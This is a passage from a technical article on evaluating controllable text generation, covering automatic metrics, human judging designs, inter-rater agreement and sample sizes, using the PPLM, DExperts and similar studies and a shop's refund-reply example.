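where $c_i$ is the requested value and $h(y_i)$ is the measured value of output $i$. Hubarava and Gao (2026), in *Taming CATS*, argue that research on controllable simplification needs this kind of measure. They trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters to rewrite texts at a requested reading grade or length, using sources that included medical texts and news, and compared the error with standard quality scores. SARI scores how well the words that a system keeps, adds and deletes match a human simplification. LENS is a learned score designed to predict human ratings.

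The scores don't always improve together. On sentences from public administration, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a requested grade reduced its average error from 6.5 grades to 2.2. SARI also improved, from 23 to 42, but LENS worsened, from 69 to 55.

Standard scores can also reward a system for copying the source. In one example, the source sentence had a grade of 12.3, and the requested grade was 9.5. One model returned the sentence unchanged. Twelve of its 14 words also appear in the human simplification, so a score based on word overlap would be fairly high.

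Hubarava and Gao found that SARI improved as control error fell in most datasets and for most attributes. Their design may explain much of this. Each requested grade was the grade of the human simplification, so output worded like the human simplification would tend to be close to the requested grade too. If a user wanted a different grade from that of the human simplification, a high SARI score could mean that the output did not match the requested grade.

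Low error can be misleading too. In the three datasets made up of single sentences, the human simplifications were about as long as the originals, so a model asked to match their length could do well by changing almost nothing. The same Llama model's average error in relative length on the public administration sentences was only 0.04. Hubarava and Gao conclude that such data contain too little variation to teach a model to shorten text. A low error also doesn't show that a rewrite is good, since nonsense can have the right length and grade.

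### What makes a score stronger

An automatic score can establish whether a system met a literal requirement, such as a date, a word limit or a required phrase. For warmth or difficulty, it can show only whether steering moved a measurable property in the intended direction, and by how much. This requires a comparison with the same system without steering. If a classifier labels 70% of the shop's steered replies and 40% of its unsteered replies as warm, steering accounts for at most 30 percentage points on that measure.

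The comparison would also reveal faults like the one that probably affected DExperts, because the two scores would be nearly identical. For rewriting tasks, another useful baseline is to return the source unchanged, since a system that can't beat it has shown no control, even if its error is small.

The test should use a measure that was not used for steering or training, preferably one built from different data. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of independent check before making claims about users. Reporting results separately for each requested value, and counting the outputs that meet every part of the request, would reveal failures that averages hide.

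A hand-labeled sample can then correct for the classifier's errors. Solving the earlier formula for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the warm replies in the sample as warm, along with 20% of the others. The true shares of warm replies would then be about 71% with steering and 29% without, a larger difference than the one between the raw scores.

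This works only if the error rates hold for the texts in question. Steering may produce more replies that the classifier wrongly labels as warm, such as cold ones padded with "so sorry". If the classifier accepted 50% of the steered replies that weren't warm, the true share of warm steered replies would be 50%, not 71%. The hand labels therefore have to come from both steered and unsteered replies, not from ordinary reviews or film comments.

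## Do people judge the controlled text as intended?

The usefulness of hand labels depends on what the judges are asked. If the shop asks whether a reply is good, one judge may think about its tone and another about the refund date, and neither answer shows whether the warmth setting works. Judges therefore need separate questions about whether the warmth changed, whether the rest of the reply stayed the same, and which reply they prefer.

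### A test for the shop

Suppose the shop wants to know whether steering makes its replies warmer without spoiling them. A sound test could go like this:

1. Collect real complaints, including some that are hard to answer warmly.
2. Produce three replies to each: one with steering, one without, and one from the same model with a plain instruction to be warm.
3. Hide which method wrote which reply, and shuffle the order.
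4. Show one group of judges single replies and ask which words on a list describe them, such as "warm", "formal", "firm" or "rushed".
5. Show a second group the clerk's draft next to each reply and ask, fact by fact, whether the reply still gets it right.
6. Show a third group, preferably customers, two replies to the same complaint and ask which they would rather receive, with "no difference" as an option.

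The hard complaints matter because a system can look controllable when the request matches what it would have written anyway. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write long or short news headlines on request. It produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the original headline had that length, but only 64.1% of the time when it didn't. They conclude that the model had learned which kinds of article usually get long headlines and partly relied on that instead of the request. An apology for a late parcel will probably sound warm with or without steering, so a refund refusal is a better test of control over warmth.

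The list of adjectives keeps judges from knowing which answer the shop wants. *Changing the Mind of Transformers for Topically-Controllable Language Generation* (2021) describes a similar test, in which workers ticked the topics they found in a text and researchers compared their choices with the topics requested. If the researchers request four topics and a worker ticks five, including three of those requested, precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. Low precision would show that steering also introduced unrequested topics, a side effect that a yes-or-no question about warmth can't detect.

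Using a separate group of judges for each question stops a judge's answer to one from influencing the next. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared human ratings from several earlier studies of rewriting. In four datasets, style and fluency ratings had correlations of 0.67 to 0.83. Good systems may do well on both, and judges who like a text may also rate it higher on everything.

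*CoCon* (2020) reports a test that asked about content separately, with three judges choosing which of two texts was closer in content to a reference text. Even that question is too broad for a letter about money, because a reply with the wrong refund date is still very close to the draft overall. The shop's judges should therefore check one fact at a time.

### Agreement and margins of error

Suppose two judges decide whether each reply is warm and agree on 80% of them. If each calls half of the replies warm, they would agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they reached:

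$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.6$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The same 80% can give a very different kappa. If both judges call 90% of the replies warm, chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, and kappa falls to about −0.11. A test containing only successfully steered replies could therefore make careful judges look unreliable. Including the unsteered replies helps avoid this.

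Raters in published tests of control often agree only modestly. For *Click* (2023), three crowdworkers compared each pair of texts for toxicity or sentiment, fluency and relevance, and their agreement was "fair to moderate", which by convention means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6.

For preferences, the main risk is reading too much into a small lead. If judges choose the steered reply in 110 of 200 comparisons, its win rate is 55%, with a 95% interval of

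$$0.55 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.07$$

or about 48% to 62%. Since this includes 50%, the test doesn't show a preference. A win rate of 55% would need about 380 comparisons for the interval to exclude 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%, the shop should plan for about 780.

All this assumes that the comparisons are independent, but researchers often have several judges look at the same pair. With three judges per pair, 200 judgments cover only about 67 pairs. If two judges' votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 judgments carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval widens to 45–65%. Adding judges can't make up for a lack of variety in the texts. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports a test in which 45 people rated 60 continuations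 of only 20 openings.

### What judges made of four decoding methods

In the studies that introduced PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and ECO Decoding, people judged the generated text. The table shows the main results for sentiment or emotion.

| Method | Judges per item | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 3, from a pool of 9 | 90 texts per version | Which of two texts fits the requested sentiment better, or both, or neither? | 74% of texts fit, compared with 19% for unsteered GPT-2 |
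| GeDi | 2 | 50 book openings per version | How positive is the text, from 1 to 5? | 3.65 when steered positive, 1.98 when steered negative, 3.18 unsteered |
| DExperts | 3 | 1,200 pairs | Which text achieves the requested sentiment better? | Chosen 62% to 78% of the time over four other systems when making positive openings negative |
| ECO Decoding | 3 experts | 10 conversations for each of 6 emotions | How well does the response fit the emotion, from 1 to 5? | 3.19, compared with 2.82 at a fixed strength |

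The judges saw a difference in the intended direction in every case. In most of the tests, they also assessed fluency, and in some they assessed relevance or coherence. None of the tests had them simply choose which text they would rather have. The published results give average ratings or shares of votes, but not how often the judges agreed.

PPLM allows the closest comparison between people and software, because Dathathri and colleagues used both to evaluate several versions of it. In an optional selection step, PPLM writes several texts, discards repetitive ones and keeps the one that its attribute model scores highest. CTRL is an older model trained to respond to labels such as a review's star rating. The last three systems were each compared separately with PPLM.

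| System | Right sentiment, judges | Right sentiment, classifier | Fluency, judges (1–5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 with selection | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| PPLM without selection | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| PPLM with selection | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 | 46.6 |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 3.54 | 37.4 |
| GPT-2 tuned for positivity | 13.3% | 77.8% | 3.31 | 217.3 |
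| Plain weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% | 3.67 | 31.7 |

The large gap for unsteered GPT-2 probably comes from neutral texts. The classifier had to label every text positive or negative, which put GPT-2 near 50%, but judges could say that neither text fit. As a result, the improvement from GPT-2 to the full PPLM was 27 percentage points according to the classifier and 54 according to the judges. Automatic scores can therefore understate control as well as overstate it.

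Selection alone raised the judges' figure from 19% to 42%, about as much as steering alone, so about half of that improvement had little to do with steering. Steering alone also lowered the fluency rating by 0.75 points but hardly changed perplexity, so judges evidently noticed damage that perplexity didn't reflect.

The classifier scored CTRL far above PPLM, but the judges saw almost no difference. CTRL supplied only 30 texts. Judges found the right sentiment in 23 of them and in 21 of the 30 PPLM texts shown alongside. The classifier accepted 29 of CTRL's texts. The judges and the classifier disagreed even more about the version of GPT-2 that other researchers had tuned for positivity. (A second table in the paper gives the judges' figure as 26.7% instead of 13.3%, which is still far below 77.8%.)

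The judges' percentages for a method also varied with the method it was compared against. The full PPLM scored 70% against CTRL, 61% against weighted decoding and 84% against the tuned GPT-2. Some of this variation may be due to differences in the samples, and the GPT-2 test covered only requests for positive text. But the judges were choosing between two texts, so the rival text may also have influenced their answers.

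The same problem appears in *DExperts* (2021). Judges found its method substantially better than its rivals at continuing negative openings positively, but a classifier labeled only 36% of the continuations positive. Judges can pick the more positive of two texts even when both are gloomy.

For toxicity, the classifier scored sets of 25 texts, while human judges compared single texts. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, found at least one toxic text among 25 continuations for 52% of openings with GPT-2 and 13% with DExperts. In 960 comparisons against four systems, judges called DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they called it more toxic. This small gap is expected, because most single texts weren't toxic under either method. If every opening carried the same risk, the classifier's results would mean that about 2.9% of single texts were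 toxic with GPT-2 and about 0.5% with DExperts.

In the evaluation of ECO Decoding, the classifier's scores were much more favorable than the experts' ratings. At a fixed control strength, the classifier detected the requested emotion in 80% of responses, but the experts' average rating for these responses was below the middle of the scale. ECO Decoding raised the experts' ratings by nearly the same amount for emotions (0.37 points) and dialogue acts (0.38), whereas the classifier's scores rose by 2.9 percentage points for emotions and 0.6 for dialogue acts.

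The experts also rated the responses as more sensible, by 0.40 points for emotions and 0.58 for dialogue acts, although Shin and colleagues had kept automatic grammar scores about the same. "Sensible" covered coherence as well as grammar, so the responses may have become more coherent. But every rating went up, including one for interest, so the experts may also have liked these responses better overall.

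GeDi's judges rated how much each text resembled a book, a question missing from most of the other tests. Their ratings show whether steering preserved the kind of text while changing its tone. The average was 4.18 for unsteered GPT-2, 4.19 with positive steering and 4.02 with negative steering. When Krause and colleagues generated positive text directly from the film-review model, the average was 2.92, and judges thought 61% of the texts resembled film reviews. Negative steering lowered positivity by 1.2 points, but positive steering raised it by only 0.5.

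### Do measures of meaning agree with people?

When a model rewrites a draft instead of continuing an opening, it has to preserve the facts in the original. Checking every fact by hand is slow, so researchers often use automatic measures of similarity. In 2023, Colombo and colleagues reported that automatic metrics agreed more with each other than with people. Newer work shows how much a metric's agreement with people depends on the texts tested.

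Most similarity measures compare the rewrite with the source. BLEU counts shared word sequences, BERTScore matches words by their vectors, and cosine similarity compares one vector per sentence. None of them accounts for which changes the user wanted. For example, a warm rewrite of "We cannot refund the delivery fee" might be "I'm so sorry, but the delivery charge isn't something we're able to return." It shares fewer words with the original than "We can refund the delivery fee" does, even though the latter reverses the meaning.

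Pauli and colleagues built a test for this problem. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that kept the content but changed the style a lot, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained a factual error. They wrote 100 of the 500 rewrites by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4o-mini. Three people rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 and agreed well about content (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77).

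The table shows each measure's correlation with human ratings of how well the rewrite preserved the content. The first two columns are averages over older datasets of system outputs and human-written rewrites. BLEURT is a learned similarity measure, and QuestEval generates questions and checks whether both texts give the same answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge takes the source, the rewrite and the requested style, and returns a score from 1 to 5.

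| Measure | System outputs | Human-written rewrites | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 judge | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

BERTScore looks slightly better than the Llama judge on the older system outputs. Pauli and colleagues suggest that successful outputs in those datasets happened to stay close to the source, so a measure could do well by rewarding similarity. That doesn't work with planted errors. On the sentiment rewrites, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −0.82, meaning that it tended to give higher scores to the rewrites that people thought had lost the content.

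The new test's figures show that a high similarity score is poor evidence that a strongly restyled reply kept its facts. Because the test is designed to make similarity misleading, the figures don't show how often BERTScore would go wrong on ordinary letters. The shop could run a similar test on its own letters by changing "14 March" to "24 March" in some and "cannot" to "can" in others, then counting how many of the errors its model judge catches.

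Pauli and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, which uses the token probabilities of a smaller model. For each token in a rewrite, the model computes a probability under three instructions: rewrite the source in the requested style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The measure keeps the highest of the three and averages the logarithms over the $n$ tokens:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\, p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\, p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right)$$

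A token lowers the score a lot only if none of the three instructions makes it likely. "Sorry" might have a probability of 0.3 under an instruction to be warm, which adds −1.2 to the sum. The wrong date "24" might have a probability of 0.001 under all three, which adds −6.9. One wrong date lowers the score about as much as six words like "sorry", so a long, very warm and correct reply could score below a curt one with the wrong date.

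With an 8-billion-parameter model, this measure had a correlation of 0.57 on the planted errors, higher than every similarity measure but well below the Llama judge. On the sentiment part, it had almost no correlation with people's judgments (0.09).

Model judges seem less reliable about style than about content. The same Llama judge's ratings of style strength correlated with human ratings at 0.63 on the new test and between 0.25 and 0.62 on five older datasets. Reliability also depends on which model is the judge. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that GPT-4 matched human ratings of content better than traditional measures did across several styles and languages, while a Llama model tended to do worse.

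### Comparing weights with the words people mark

Judges can also mark the words that decided their choice, and researchers can compare these marks with a method's token weights. Suppose a customer prefers a 30-word reply and marks "sorry", "14" and "March". If the five words with the highest weights include "14" and "March", they contain two of the three marked words, while five random words would contain 0.5 on average. A second customer's marks are a stricter standard, since a method can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other. In Wu and colleagues' study of fine-grained feedback, two workers seldom marked exactly the same span.

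The main published tests of TI-DPO, AttentionPO, GAW-PO and SCAR use benchmarks, model judges or reward scores, so they don't show whether people judge the text as intended. TI-DPO's examples look sensible but include no human ratings, so they don't show this either.

A method could fail the comparison and still produce better text. Tian and Zhang's tests on code showed that emphasizing only the words people mark isn't always most helpful. In the refund letter, putting weight on "by", which leads to the date, might help a training method, although customers would mark only "14 March".

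Matching the marks perfectly doesn't guarantee better text either. If a method puts all its weight on "14 March", the model may learn to copy the date from the draft, or it may learn to write "14" more often, including in letters where the refund is due on another day. A method that ignores the direction of an influence could also give a marked word a large weight but push its probability the wrong way.

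People may not know what influenced their judgment. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone led people to overlook errors. When this happens, few people will mark the word "definitely" as their reason for trusting a false statement. They will more likely mark the statement itself.

It would be more informative to train the same model separately with weights from human marks, weights from attribution, and attribution weights shuffled among the tokens. Judges could then compare the resulting texts without knowing which weights were used. Matching the human marks would be a sensible goal if they led to better replies than attribution did, but a poor match wouldn't matter much if attribution led to better replies.

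### When judges want different things

Low agreement between judges, as measured by kappa, can have several causes. If one judge says a reply kept the refund date and another says it didn't, one of them is wrong, and we can check which. If they disagree about warmth, they may understand the word differently. If they disagree about which reply they would rather receive, both may be right.

Showing judges some of the same pairs again a week later would help separate carelessness from taste. Someone who makes the same choice 90% of the time but agrees with other judges only 60% of the time probably has a stable preference of their own. Throwing out that judge's answers as noise would raise the agreement figure but make the test less accurate.

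Majority votes also hide such differences. Dathathri and colleagues took the majority of three judges for each pair, and *CoCon* did the same. If 40% of customers prefer a blunt reply to an apologetic one, the majority of three randomly chosen customers would prefer the blunt reply only 35% of the time.

Training can do far more to a minority preference than voting does. If 60% of people prefer the apologetic reply, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward that is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either reply. The formula for the best model under the drift penalty then gives

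$$\frac{\pi(\text{apologetic})}{\pi(\text{blunt})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model writes the apologetic reply 60% of the time, the same as its share of the preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes about 58 apologetic replies for every blunt one, so the 40% who prefer a blunt reply get one less than 2% of the time. This can happen even when every label is correct and the reward model predicts the overall split perfectly.

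A single set of token weights has the same limitation. Suppose "sorry" should have a weight of +1 for 60% of customers and −1 for the other 40%. The average is +0.2, the same as for a word everyone slightly likes. Training on the average makes "sorry" more common for everyone, including the 40% who dislike it. If the split were even, the average would be zero, and "sorry" would look like a word nobody cared about.

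Misjudging toxicity can do real harm. Alisa Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, cite research showing that classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups or is written by members of racial minorities. A system that steers away from text such a classifier rates as toxic may therefore avoid the way some people write. Liu and colleagues hope for detoxification that adapts to the user, for example in how it treats slurs that a group has reclaimed.

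The shop could keep separate weights for groups of customers with different preferences, or let people set the tone with sliders like those in the user study. Either way, it would have to report results by group, and small groups give imprecise results. If business customers account for 40 of the 200 comparisons and choose the steered reply 55% of the time, their confidence interval runs from 40% to 70%. To learn what they want, the shop would have to recruit far more of them than their share of its complaints suggests.
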